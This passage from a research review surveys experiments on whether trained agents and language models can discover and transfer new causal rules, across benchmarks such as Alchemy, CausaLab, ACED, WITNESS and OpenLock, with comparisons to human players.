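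The researchers also checked whether simpler strategies could explain the score. One was to repeat whichever setting had given the goal variable its highest value. Another was to find the setting that changed the goal variable most, and reverse its sign if the goal variable fell. These strategies can miss the best setting because the environment shrinks negative sums to a fifth of their size. Suppose, ignoring noise, that A influences the goal variable E with a weight of −1.5 and B influences it with a weight of 1.25. Setting A to 4 gives −6, which shrinks to −1.2, and setting B to 4 raises E to 5. Both strategies would therefore choose B, although setting A to −4 would raise E to 6. The trained agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched those of either strategy, or of two others based on correlations.

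The agents needed to experiment during the test to do well. Agents trained and tested without the five experimental steps did much worse, and so did agents that could only watch the variables during those steps.

This evidence is stronger than the quiz results in one respect, because the test broke a rule that had held throughout training. But the agent may not have worked out the causal graph. It sets every variable once, so it observes the total effect of D on E directly, whether that effect runs through one arrow or three. To choose well, the agent only has to compare five effects and allow for how negative values shrink.

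### Why the agent could use an effect it had never seen

Bayesian theory makes this success look surprising. An imitator that had learned the training distribution exactly would give zero probability to any graph in which D influences E. If it set D and E then jumped, it would attribute the jump to noise and try to raise E another way. The trained agent must have departed from this ideal, and it scored better as a result. It had probably seen so many other variables influence one another that it treated D and E the same way.

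Further experiments with less varied training graphs support this explanation. Five variables form 20 ordered pairs, such as A influencing B. The main training set excluded only one of these pairs and contained 1,277 graph structures.

| Influences excluded from training, out of 20 | Graph structures left | Result on the same held-out graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,277 | Close to the best possible reward |
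| 4 | 428 | Some generalisation, but weaker |
| 8 | 195 | Poor, with overfitting as training continued |

The agents in all three rows trained on unlimited episodes, since even a single structure allows endless combinations of weights, so more episodes couldn't make up for a lack of variety in the graphs. Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun agents likewise needed thousands of different levels before they did well on new ones, but Lampinen's agents needed variety in causal structure.

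Another test changed the relationships between variables. An agent trained on graphs with only linear effects still earned over 75% of the best possible reward when the test graphs shrank negative values.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode. A cue marked those five, and the expert experimented only on them. The agent learned to set each relevant variable once and leave the rest alone, even in graphs with unfamiliar sets of relevant variables. It was therefore doing more than replaying a memorised sequence, although the cue meant it did not have to find the relevant variables itself.

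The last set of environments used images. Objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and the agent earns a reward for picking an object that is unique in whichever feature counts in that episode. It has three trials to alter objects and find out which feature counts, then a final trial in which it can't alter anything. The agent handled new combinations of features and a harder starting arrangement of objects, but it had met all three possible rules in training. It learned these tasks much better when it also had to predict written explanations, for example that shape was the correct feature.

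Only a test with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, held out one of the rules. Chinchilla read four example games in which two of the features mattered, then played a game in which the third did. It succeeded reliably only when the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning. When texture was the held-out feature, Chinchilla did much worse if the expert in the examples stopped experimenting once it had found the answer, because the expert then never tested texture.

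### Robots, coloured objects and XLand

Some well-known environments have causality in their names or descriptions but don't test whether an agent can work out a new causal graph.

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble et al., 2020) simulates a three-fingered robot that builds shapes out of blocks. A researcher can set the mass, size and colour of the blocks, the friction of the floor, gravity and the goal. Each variable has two separate ranges, so agents can train on one and be tested on the other. Block masses, for example, are between 0.015 and 0.045 in one range and between 0.045 and 0.1 in the other. Changing these variables alters the parameters and goals but not the causal structure, and a pushed block always moves according to the same laws.

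Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 agents, none of which learned to stack two blocks. In the simpler pushing task, agents trained with a single goal position did badly with other positions, while those trained with varied goals did well. Agents trained with every variable changing at once learned almost nothing, even after 100 million steps. The researchers suggest that these agents may have needed more training, or that no single strategy works for every combination of masses, sizes and friction when the agent isn't told their values. An agent that estimated these quantities from its first few pushes might avoid the second problem. *Exploring CausalWorld* (2024) later used the same environment to study how training on varied tasks affects transfer, and noted that no earlier work known to its authors had made this a primary aim.

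*Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) introduces a "chemistry" environment that has little in common with Alchemy's chemistries. It shows several objects in fixed positions, and changing the colour of one may change the colours of others, with probabilities that depend on a causal graph. A researcher can specify this graph or have the program draw it at random. In the main evaluation, however, each model learns from one graph and then predicts the results of interventions in new episodes with the same graph. The graph varies only between experiments, so the scores measure how well a model learns a particular graph over many episodes.

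A second environment, in which heavier blocks push lighter ones, does include a transfer test. Darker blocks are heavier, so a model that has learned this can infer the causal graph from the shades and predict how blocks in unfamiliar shades will interact, without experimenting. When colours gave no clue to weight, the models still predicted later images fairly well, but an agent that planned with the models did little better than chance. Ke and colleagues conclude that researchers should test both how well a model predicts and whether it helps an agent reach goals.

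DeepMind's XLand comes closer to a test with resampled rules. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes the original version, in which each task combines a game, a 3D world and sometimes other players. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) adds production rules, which determine what objects turn into when certain conditions hold. The environment can hide some or all of these rules from the agent. The agent, AdA, keeps its memory across trials of the same task, so it can discover a hidden rule in an early trial and use it in later ones.

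Because the rules, the layout of the world and the goal can all differ between tasks, an overall score doesn't measure how well AdA discovers rules. A tester could run the same tasks with the rules visible and then hidden, and measure how much the score drops when AdA has to discover them. V-MPO's Alchemy scores with and without the chemistry as an input allow a similar comparison.

### Good performance without the answer

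More recently, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) test what a trained system has learned about cause and effect separately from how well it performs. In *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, they freeze the system after training and test whether its internal state contains the answers to questions about what each action does. A full answer gives the variable the action directly affects, the resulting value, the conditions under which the effect occurs and the delay before it.

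A system can earn full reward without having these answers. Suppose a button lights a lamp directly in one house and through a relay in another. An agent that earns a point for a lit lamp presses the button in both houses and gets the same reward. If it learns only from rewards, it can't tell which house it is in. Zhang and colleagues prove that when two equally likely environments produce the same training data but require different answers to a question, no system can answer correctly more than half the time. This is compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which requires competence under many changes to the environment, such as the removal of the relay.

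In one set of small simulated worlds, a trained model predicted the next state of the variables with 90.5% accuracy. But when Zhang and colleagues used its predictions to list which action directly affects which variable, the list scored only 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and false links. Their own method, which records a link only after controlled comparisons support it, scored 0.79.

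Another experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. The model was given a record of controlled interventions in a simulated world, followed by a yes-or-no question about an action's direct target or delay. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answer from the model's internal activity, using 504 questions from twelve families of worlds, and tested them on 360 questions from six other families. Qwen's weights never changed, so this split tests whether the classifiers generalise, not whether an agent can learn in an unfamiliar world.

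The best classifier scored 0.958 on the six new families, 0.847 when actions and variables had different names, and 0.583 on questions where an effect's delay had changed. The score of 0.958 is less impressive given that a classifier that saw only the question's wording, with no evidence about the world, scored 0.736. There may have been only twelve questions about changed delays, since every score on them is a multiple of one twelfth. The drop to 0.583 is therefore weak evidence about how much Qwen's activity reveals about changed delays.

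Zhang and colleagues also tested TD-MPC2, a pretrained model for controlling simulated bodies. A classifier identified the direction of an action's effect from the model's predictions 91.9% of the time. When the researchers reversed one actuator, a motor that drives one of the body's joints, accuracy for that actuator fell to 5.7%. This drop is unsurprising because the frozen model could not learn of the change.

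The researchers then corrected the predictions using five test states per actuator. Adjusting all the predictions at once raised accuracy for the reversed actuator to 69.4% but more than doubled the error for movements that the reversal hadn't affected. A second method, which checked each actuator separately and changed only those that seemed reversed, reached 94.8% and left the other predictions intact. It needed so little evidence because it allowed only two possibilities for each actuator, normal or reversed. The researchers supplied that constraint, so the result shows how useful such knowledge is but not that a system can learn it.

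*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) deals with environments whose causal links depend on a hidden state. The agent receives a bonus for visiting states in which it is uncertain about the links, and it tests them by setting some variables and observing the others. This bonus avoids the noisy TV problem, but the agent could still keep returning to a state where no available experiment would resolve its uncertainty.

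### What each experiment held out

The experiments differ most in whether the test broke a rule that held during training. Dasgupta's held-out graphs obeyed every constraint of the training generator. Lampinen's main test introduced an influence that the training generator never produced, and a second test added a new kind of relationship between variables. In both tests, the agent could still rely on the same number of variables, the same actions and the same routine for experimenting.

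| Experiment | What varied in training | What was new in the test | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-node quiz | Arrows and their signs, with the nodes in a fixed order | 408 of 59,049 graphs | The agent can work out a new graph that obeys familiar constraints |
| Imitation with five variables | Order, arrows, weights and noise | Graphs in which D influences E | The agent can find and use an effect that never occurred in training |
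| Imitation with ten variables | The same, plus which five variables matter | Some sets of relevant variables, and some influences between them | The agent can apply its routine to a new set of variables when a cue marks them |
| Unique objects | Objects, and which of three features counts | Feature combinations, or a harder arrangement | The agent can identify a familiar rule with new objects |
| CausalWorld | Nothing, goals only, or goals and physical parameters | Goals or parameters, depending on the test | The agent's skills survive changes that leave the causal structure alone |
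| Ke's coloured objects | Episodes with one graph | More episodes with that graph | The model has learned one graph |
| Ke's shaded blocks | Blocks in some shades | Blocks in other shades | The model has learned that darker blocks are heavier |
| XLand 2.0 | Rules, worlds, goals and other players | New tasks | The agent adapts to new tasks, but not necessarily by discovering rules |
| Classifiers on Qwen | Twelve families of worlds, for the classifiers only | Six other families, new names and changed delays | The language model's activity contains the answer in a form that carries over |
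| TD-MPC2 | Three control tasks, for the classifier only | One reversed actuator | The correction method can find the change and leave the rest alone |

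## Language models in worlds with resampled causal rules

Most of the agents in the earlier experiments practised on an environment before facing new versions of it, but a language model usually has had no such practice. It has learned to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, and its weights stay fixed while it plays. Anything it learns about the current rules has to come from its context, the text it can read when it chooses its next move.

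Pretraining therefore takes the place of meta-learning's slow loop, although it isn't aimed at Alchemy. General reading may lead a model to predict that two red potions do the same thing, but it gives the model no basis for predicting that red and green are opposites. Wang and colleagues report a billion training episodes for V-MPO (100 million by their step count), whereas the language model has to learn both the constraints and the chemistry in the ten trials of its first episode. A tester can state the constraints in the prompt, which leaves only the chemistry to learn. The change in score then shows how much not knowing the constraints had hurt performance.

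Pretraining data may also include descriptions of the test, a risk that doesn't arise with trained agents. Resampling protects only the rules of the current episode. No document describes a chemistry that the generator has just drawn, but a description of Alchemy's regularities has been public since 2021. When Sawyer and colleagues questioned their models about the game, the answers showed no knowledge of the potion pairs or the range of stone values and little knowledge of the rest. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, tests models in five virtual worlds, each with around five laws unlike those on Earth, and keeps the details secret so that they don't enter training data. This protects the regularities as well as the rules, but other researchers can't examine the worlds.

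A language model also needs a harness, the software that feeds it observations, stores its memory and carries out its actions. Every score below measures the combined performance of a model and its harness.

### Alchemy as text

Sawyer and colleagues released the first version of their study in December 2024 and revised it in October 2025. The revised version tests Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini and GPT-4o on Alchemy. All except GPT-4o reason at length before answering.

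The researchers began with a simpler game, Feature World, in which one hidden feature, such as being blue, makes an object worth a point. The model picks up objects until it finds a rewarding one or reaches a limit, set at the number of steps a perfect player might need. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 matched or nearly matched the perfect player. When the reward depended on a combination of features, such as red and square, most models did much worse, but Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to perfect. The better models could therefore choose informative actions, at least when one action didn't affect the next.

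In text Alchemy, the model reads a list of stones with their features and values and a numbered list of potions, then names a stone and either a potion or the cauldron. Episodes have the usual ten trials, and the causal graph may have missing edges, but the cube is never rotated. The text removes one obstacle that probably held V-MPO back. A red potion is labelled "red" wherever it appears in the list, so the model can easily recognise two red potions as the same kind of thing.

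Sawyer and colleagues ran ten episodes in each of four conditions, with each of two aids either present or absent. They divided each trial's score by the oracle's score for the same stones and potions. The random heuristic scores about 0.5 on this scale, based on Wang and colleagues' figures.

The first aid was a statement of some of Alchemy's regularities: the lowest and highest stone values, the three pairs of opposite potions, and the fact that potions of one colour always have the same effect on the same kind of stone. It left out the facts that potions act along parallel edges and that edges may be missing. With the second aid, the model wrote a summary after every trial, based on that trial and its previous summary. During the next trial, it saw the new summary instead of the earlier events. Without this aid, it saw the full record of the episode so far.

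To measure improvement, the researchers subtracted the score in the first trial from the average of the last five.

| Aid | Average scores | Models that improved significantly within the episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini beat the random heuristic; Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o didn't | None |
| Stated regularities | Much higher for Claude 3.7, o4-mini and GPT-4o, slightly higher for Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7 |
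| Summaries | Higher for all four, but by less than with stated regularities | Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7, GPT-4o |
| Both | Much the same as with stated regularities alone, slightly higher for GPT-4o | Similar to the results with either aid |

Without aids, the models did not improve across trials, but for different reasons. Gemini 2.5 learned enough in the first trial to do well, then got no better. The other models did poorly from the first trial onward.

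Sawyer and colleagues call improvement across trials meta-learning, but it belongs to the fast loop, since the model is learning about a single chemistry. They cleared the context after each episode, so a model couldn't carry any constraints into the next. In a small side experiment closer to the slow loop, they put up to four records of Gemini 2.5 Pro's first trials, each from a different chemistry, into the prompts of GPT-4o and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. One record helped Flash slightly, and adding more didn't help further. The records mostly lowered GPT-4o's scores. Four first trials contain little evidence about what all chemistries have in common, so a model might still be able to learn the constraints from a longer history.

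### What the summaries contain

In the episode described earlier, a player who knows the value rule can deduce from the starting stones that large blue pointy stones are best. The published summary that Gemini 2.5 wrote after the first trial, without being told any of the regularities, gave the highest value seen so far as 1. It listed four kinds of stone as worth 1, including the large blue pointy stone, which is worth 15, and the small purple round stone, which by the value rule is worth −3.

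By the fifth trial, Gemini had found the best kind of stone and put one straight into the cauldron. But it still listed pink potions in its summary as having no effect, having tried pink on a small stone in the first trial. It had also noted that turquoise makes small purple stones large. Gemini had collected useful facts about this chemistry without working out one of the rules behind them, that pink and turquoise have opposite effects. With that rule, it could have inferred from the turquoise result that pink makes large purple stones small.

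Sawyer and colleagues argue that summarising helps a model extract much the same information that the stated regularities provide, because adding summaries to stated regularities brought little further gain. But the summary replaced the record of earlier trials, so summaries may have helped simply because the model had far less text to read. A condition with both the summary and the full record would have separated the two effects. There is some sign that summaries changed how Gemini 2.5 played, since with them it cut its potion use over the episode, as the ideal observer does, and by much more than the other models did.

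Claude 3.7 did as well as before when the researchers removed any one of the three stated facts, but its score fell sharply when they removed all three. GPT-4o no longer significantly beat the random heuristic when they removed even one. Even with the regularities stated, Claude 3.7 put at least one stone of negative value into the cauldron in 20–25% of trials, an elementary mistake that the random heuristic never makes.

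Ten episodes per condition is a small sample. The random heuristic's published margin of error implies that its average over ten episodes would have a standard error of about 15 points, or 0.05 on the oracle's scale. Comparing players on the same episodes reduces this error somewhat. The large effects of stated regularities are probably real, but non-significant results, such as o4-mini's lack of significant improvement with summaries, are weak evidence of no effect. With four models in four conditions, each measure also involves 16 tests at the 5% level, so one false positive would be unsurprising.

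Taking notes doesn't always help models improve, even newer ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times. The models had the rulebook and were encouraged to take notes and learn from mistakes, but their scores didn't rise with practice. Since the rules were known from the start, the models failed to learn strategy.

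### A silent change of chemistry

Sawyer and colleagues also joined two episodes, so that the chemistry changed without notice after the tenth trial while the model kept its memory. An ideal observer for the ordinary game could not account for the change, since it assigns zero probability to one within an episode. The models had summaries and were told the value range and the potion pairs, all of which remained true. The researchers left out the statement that potions always have the same effects.

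The performance of Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 dropped at the change and then recovered fully. GPT-4o did well and improved during the first ten trials, but afterwards it was indistinguishable from the random heuristic, as was o4-mini. Learning one chemistry evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can discard it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, also recovered, so recovery doesn't require such reasoning.

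Without summaries or stated facts, the performance of Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 also collapsed after the change. These aids may have helped because a summary can be corrected, whereas a full record keeps ten trials of obsolete results in the model's context. However, the researchers removed both aids at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered.

These models are now several generations old, and there appears to be no published test of their successors on Alchemy. Later studies of the game, including those by Saha and colleagues and by Elmoznino and colleagues, trained their own networks instead, so evidence about newer models has to come from other environments.

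### CausaLab and remembered causal facts

Many tests of causal reasoning ask about topics people have written about, such as whether smoking causes cancer. A model can answer these questions from memory, and critics of such tests call a model that does so a "causal parrot". *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating a new structural causal model for every episode. A structural causal model is a causal graph with an equation for each variable. The variables have familiar names such as temperature and conductivity, but the program picks the graph's arrows and the numbers in the equations at random, so remembered physics doesn't help.

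The setting is a laboratory with crystals. The agent reads a few earlier measurements, experiments on one crystal, and then predicts the resonance frequency of a second crystal that obeys the same equations. Suppose that

frequency = 20 + 2 × temperature + conductivity.

If the second crystal has a temperature of 30 and a conductivity of 40, its frequency is 120. The agent never sees this frequency, and the second crystal's properties differ from the first's, so copying an earlier measurement won't work.

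An experiment here is slightly weaker than the interventions in the borrowed house, because the agent sets only a property's base value and the property's causes still add their influence. If temperature equals its base value plus twice the acidity reading, and that reading is 10, setting the base value to 50 gives a temperature of 70. The prompt explains this and states that the relationships are linear and contain no loops, so the model has to find only the current graph and numbers.

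At every step, the agent also writes down which arrows it believes exist and its equation for the frequency. Yang and colleagues score the arrows with F1, which combines the share of listed arrows that are real (precision) with the share of real arrows that the agent listed (recall). An F1 of 1 means the agent listed every real arrow and no others. Each cell of the table covers about 50 episodes. Agents started with two measurements, and the limit on further experiments rose from 8 for three variables to 24 for seven.

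| Variables | GPT-5.2: correct predictions | GPT-5.2: graph F1 | GPT-5-mini: correct predictions | GPT-5-mini: graph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 90% | 0.89 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.96 | 48% | 0.79 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.91 | 18% | 0.70 |
| 6 | 80% | 0.84 | 24% | 0.63 |
| 7 | 64% | 0.75 | 16% | 0.52 |

GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, recovered small graphs almost perfectly and larger ones fairly well. Yang and colleagues put more weight on a case with six variables, 20 measurements and no experiments, in which GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time but had a graph F1 of only 0.47. They take this as a sign that a model can predict correctly without knowing the mechanism.

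The detailed scores suggest a milder reading, that GPT-5.2 identified the part of the mechanism the question was about. Every arrow it listed was real, and it found all the arrows into the frequency, with the right numbers. It missed the arrows among the other properties, but it didn't need those for the prediction, and passive measurements often can't settle them.

Another result suggests that the graph scores can understate what an agent has worked out. With four variables, three experiments and no earlier measurements, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in every episode, but its F1 for the arrows into the frequency was only 0.32. A wrong equation is very unlikely to give the right answer every time. Most likely, the model worked out the equation but didn't enter it properly in its written hypothesis, which is what F1 scores.

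GPT-5-mini shows the opposite gap, finding most of the arrows in the causal graph but often predicting the wrong values. When the researchers kept the four-variable graphs but made the relationships quadratic, correct predictions fell from 48% to 24%, while graph F1 fell only from 0.79 to 0.74.

GPT-5-mini's choice of experiments also limited its performance. When the researchers supplied the results of a well-chosen series of experiments, its correct predictions rose from 48% to 90% with four variables and from 24% to 44% with six, although graph F1 fell slightly. It usually stopped with about half of its experiments unused, and in the failed runs its final hypothesis often contradicted data it had already collected. Asking it to check the hypothesis against the data before answering raised correct predictions from 48% to 60%. That is only six more successes in 50, which could be chance,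 but the failure resembles V-MPO's in that both had evidence they didn't use.

### Realistic stories with random causes

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models in environments where remembered facts are misleading. In its repair task, the output of a production system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has fallen, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls to change, and by how much. The names, units and story are realistic, but the program assigns each control's causal role at random, so a model that relies on its knowledge of greenhouses will often test the wrong control.

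An answer is accepted if the fix recovers at least 90% of the best available improvement and the agent's account of the causes is mostly right. On 54 test worlds, GPT-6 Astra had 43% of its answers accepted, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models were below 4%. No model fixed more than 6% of the worlds in which two independent causes each explained part of the loss.

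The simulator can grade every experiment as if it were the final answer, so Chen and colleagues could see how far each investigation got. The two GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the right direction in nearly 90% of worlds, but tried a working combination and dose in only about half. Across all models, agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. These agents failed mostly because they did not find the evidence they needed, unlike V-MPO, which had evidence but did not use it.

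ACED also found that summaries can do worse than the full history. Its agents normally see only their latest result and their own notes, though they can run code on the stored data. With the full history instead, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%, and that of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, rose from 4% to 19%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 didn't change. In Alchemy, replacing the full history with summaries had helped. Perhaps the newer models make better use of long records, so the information lost in notes now outweighs the benefit of a shorter record. The tasks also differ, since an Alchemy chemistry fits into a dozen lines of notes and the results of 15 experiments on a greenhouse may not.

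### WITNESS and the value of knowing the rules

*WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how much of a model's difficulty lies in discovering rules. In its puzzles, modelled on the video game *The Witness*, the agent draws a path across a grid from start to goal, and hidden rules determine which paths the game accepts. After a wrong answer, the game highlights the cells that broke a rule, and the agent must infer the rule from this feedback. The rules are constraints on paths rather than causal graphs, but they pose the same problem of experimenting first and then acting on the result.

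An automated pipeline built 35 of the 47 games, including all 17 in the private test set. The other 12 use rules from the original video game. The pipeline writes two separate programs for each proposed rule and rejects the rule if their outputs keep differing. It then generates levels and discards any that random play solves more than 0.4% of the time or that simple strategies can solve. These checks and others removed 97% of the candidate levels. The finished games are fixed, however. Their rules are not drawn anew for each episode with known probabilities, as Alchemy's are, so nobody can calculate how well an ideal observer would do.

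Ning and colleagues use people as the reference instead. If an agent solves a level, its score for that level is

(average human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15,

and an unsolved level scores zero. The human figure comes from team members who solved the level without being told the rules, and it includes their failed attempts. Later levels count for more, with level 5 weighing five times as much as level 1, and the total runs from 0 to 100. An agent that matches the human pace on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40. One that solves all five levels with twice as many actions as people scores only 25. The measure therefore punishes long experimentation heavily, even when it succeeds.

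Claude Fable 5 scored highest of 18 models on the private games, with 36.4 over the first five levels. It solved 24% of all levels. A run ends at the first unsolved level, and the levels after it count as failures.

To separate discovering rules from following them, Ning and colleagues wrote out the true rules of eight held-out public games and added them to the prompt. As a control, they added general advice of the same length instead. Both texts also included an explanation of which action moves in which direction.

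| Model | No extra text | General advice | True rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after ten rounds of training on other games | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 |

When given the rules, Opus 5 solved all five levels in every run, at close to human efficiency or better. Its earlier shortfall therefore came almost entirely from not knowing them. The small model gained only 2.1 points from the rules, and it gained half as much from general advice. It couldn't reliably draw valid paths even when it knew what made them valid, so its low score without the rules is little evidence of how well it can discover them.

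*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 70 text games with hidden rules and goals. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games without help. When the researchers stated the rules, it won 69 and almost stopped using the sandbox that many of the games provide for experiments. Opus 5 won 50 without being told any rules. People designed these games by hand, so the result doesn't depend on peculiarities of generated puzzles.

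The prompts in these two studies contained the current rules, much as the strongest aid given to V-MPO contained the current chemistry. Sawyer and colleagues gave their models only regularities that hold in every chemistry, so the models still had to discover the current one. Gains from being given the current rules show that a model can act on them, while gains from general regularities show that it can use constraints to learn faster. The latter ability is closer to what resampled rules are meant to test.

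### How the harness changes the score

The standard WITNESS harness describes the board in text characters. When Ning and colleagues replaced the text with the raw grid of pixel values, Opus 5's score on the private games went from 30.6 to 30.3, but Kimi K3's fell from 24.6 to 8.7. Testing only the pixel version would have made Kimi K3 look far worse at discovering rules.

Letting models write and run code had a larger effect. In a harness called Prime Agent, Opus 5 scored 68.1, partly through programs that submitted path after path until one worked. The score was 55.3 without the levels that code solved by trial and error or while the model wasn't observing the game. It was 4.4 counting only levels where the model wrote out the winning moves itself. Both recalculations also gave no credit for levels after the first excluded one, so they probably understate what the model could do alone.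 Still, a program that can try hundreds of paths gets around the pipeline's screening, which removed levels that a single random path was likely to solve.

### Training on hidden rules

Ning and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning on 22 games, rewarding it for solving levels and slightly penalising each call to the model. Training across games provides the slow loop that language models otherwise lack in these tests. On the private games, whose rules never appeared in training, its score rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and it solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67. Its scores also rose by an average of 4.1 percentage points on four outside tests of rule discovery and hypothesis testing, such as breaking invented ciphers. A 9-billion-parameter model didn't improve under the same training.

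Much of the benefit of training seems to be in following rules rather than discovering them. On the eight public games, training raised the model's score by 8 points when it was not given the true rules and by 38 points when it was. The larger gain came even though the trained model produced no plan in more than half of its turns with the rules, and the harness made a random move in those turns. Four of the eight games recombine rules from the training set, which may have made the stated rules easier to apply.

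The small gain on new rules also fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that imitators needed a wide variety of causal graphs in training to do well on unfamiliar ones, since Qwen's training games covered only 22 sets of rules.

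## Comparisons with people

Unlike WITNESS, Alchemy has no proper human baseline, because Wang and colleagues report only informal play by people. OpenLock, a simpler game, provides the most direct evidence on whether people and machines transfer causal knowledge the same way.

### An escape room with two causal graphs

Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues (2018), in *Human Causal Transfer*, asked students to escape from virtual rooms. Each room had seven levers and a locked door. In each attempt, the player could move two levers and then push the door, after which the room reset. Players had 30 attempts to find every combination that opened the door. They had to discover that only the grey levers mattered and that the white ones never moved.

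The harder rooms have four grey levers and three solutions. In a common-cause room, one lever frees the other three, and any of those unlocks the door. If that lever is A, the solutions are A then B, A then C, and A then D. In a common-effect room, B, C and D each free A, and A unlocks the door, so the solutions are B then A, C then A, and D then A. Easier rooms have three grey levers and two solutions.

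When an OpenLock player enters a new room, the levers have moved but the shape of the causal graph is usually the same. The player can then reuse the whole graph and only has to find out which lever has which role. In Alchemy, by contrast, a red potion looks the same in every episode, but its effect changes, and the shape of the graph can change too.

Edmonds, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Theory-based Causal Transfer*, point out that an ideal player needs at most one more attempt than there are solutions to finish a room. In a common-cause room with four grey levers, for example, the player can use the first attempt to push three of them. If none moves, the fourth must be A, and the player can finish the room in three more attempts.

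### What people carried over

The 2018 experiment had 240 students in six groups of 40. Two groups played five four-lever rooms, all with the same graph shape. The other four groups played six three-lever rooms with one shape and then a single four-lever room, which had the same shape for two groups and the other shape for the rest. The researchers excluded another 15 students who never completed a room, which makes the human results look slightly better.

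Students needed fewer attempts as they played more rooms. In the final four-lever room, students who had practised on the same graph shape needed fewer attempts than those who had practised on the other, whether the room was common-cause (p = 0.01) or common-effect (p < 0.001). All four groups had the same chance to learn the controls and the meaning of the colours, so the difference must come from the graph shape. Practising on the same shape may have helped students, practising on the other may have hindered them, or both may have happened.

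### Reinforcement learning agents in the same rooms

Edmonds and colleagues also trained a standard reinforcement learning agent, giving it 300 attempts per room and 100 passes through the training rooms. In the final rooms, only 16–42% of its attempts opened the door. When it trained on four-lever rooms from the start, it got worse with practice.

The agent's network had no memory, which was a serious handicap. Its input was the levers' colours and positions and the state of the door, which look the same at the start of every attempt. It had no record of which levers it had already tried, so it couldn't work out their roles during play as the students did. Adding the number of solutions found to its input made no difference.

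The 2019 study tested six more algorithms. The agents trained on six three-lever rooms and then on five four-lever rooms, with 200 passes through each set and 700 attempts per room. Three of the algorithms could learn the four-lever rooms from scratch. Training on the three-lever rooms first helped only one of these three, and only in common-cause rooms. In every other case, the agents did worse than those that had skipped the three-lever rooms.

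Six rooms offer very little variety for this kind of training compared with what the CoinRun agents and Lampinen and colleagues' imitators needed. An agent that passes through the same six rooms 200 times can memorise them. The students could learn from six rooms partly because they already knew a lot about levers and locks. The comparison shows that people need far fewer rooms than these algorithms, but it doesn't show how well the algorithms would do if trained on thousands of different rooms.

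Edmonds and colleagues also wrote a Bayesian program that did about as well as the students under the same conditions, with 30 attempts and one visit per room. They gave it three possible graph shapes in advance: common cause, common effect and a simple chain. It then learned which shape was likely and which colours and positions went with levers that moved. Like Alchemy's ideal observer, the program shows what knowledge is enough to do well, but the researchers had built much of that knowledge into it.

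### Language models in OpenLock

In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested four language models in four-lever rooms. The models read a description of the room and a full record of their earlier actions and results. Each model played about 30 rooms of each shape without help. In a second experiment, the prompt also listed all three solutions to an earlier room with the same shape but a different arrangement of levers. The human figures come from the 2018 study.

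| Player | Rooms solved without help (common cause / common effect) | Average attempts without help | Average attempts after an earlier room | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% / 65% | 20.7 | 13.9 | −33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 67% | 15.8 | 17.4 | +11% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 68% / 87% | 15.7 | 12.9 | −18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% / 100% | 9.1 | 7.3 | −19% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97% / 86% | 19.4 | 17.3 | −10% |

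Without help, every model solved more rooms than people did, and all but DeepSeek needed significantly fewer attempts. The text format contributed to this advantage. When the models played from images, as people do, GPT-5.2 solved only 39% of common-cause rooms and 10% of common-effect rooms, while Gemini still solved them all.

People benefited most from experience in earlier rooms, and Gemini was the only model with a statistically significant gain. This experience cut the attempts people needed for their first solution from 9.0 to 5.0, but no model found its first solution significantly faster. Gemini improved on the second solution, which took 1.1 further attempts instead of 3.3. DeepSeek's second solution took 5.6 further attempts instead of 7.5.

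Xiang and colleagues conclude that the gap is qualitative. In their view, people have an abstract idea of the causal structure that guides them from their first move in a new room, while models have to find one solution there before they can use what they know. There are other explanations for the difference at the first solution, though chance is an unlikely one, because an effect as large as the human one would very probably have shown up in 60 runs per model.

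### Is the difference one of kind?

People and models had different information about earlier rooms. The students had played six rooms, failed attempts included, while the models read three successful combinations. The example that Xiang and colleagues print identifies levers only by position, as in "Push LOWERLEFT lever, then push UPPERLEFT lever", so a model couldn't learn from such a list that only grey levers matter, as the students could from every room they played.

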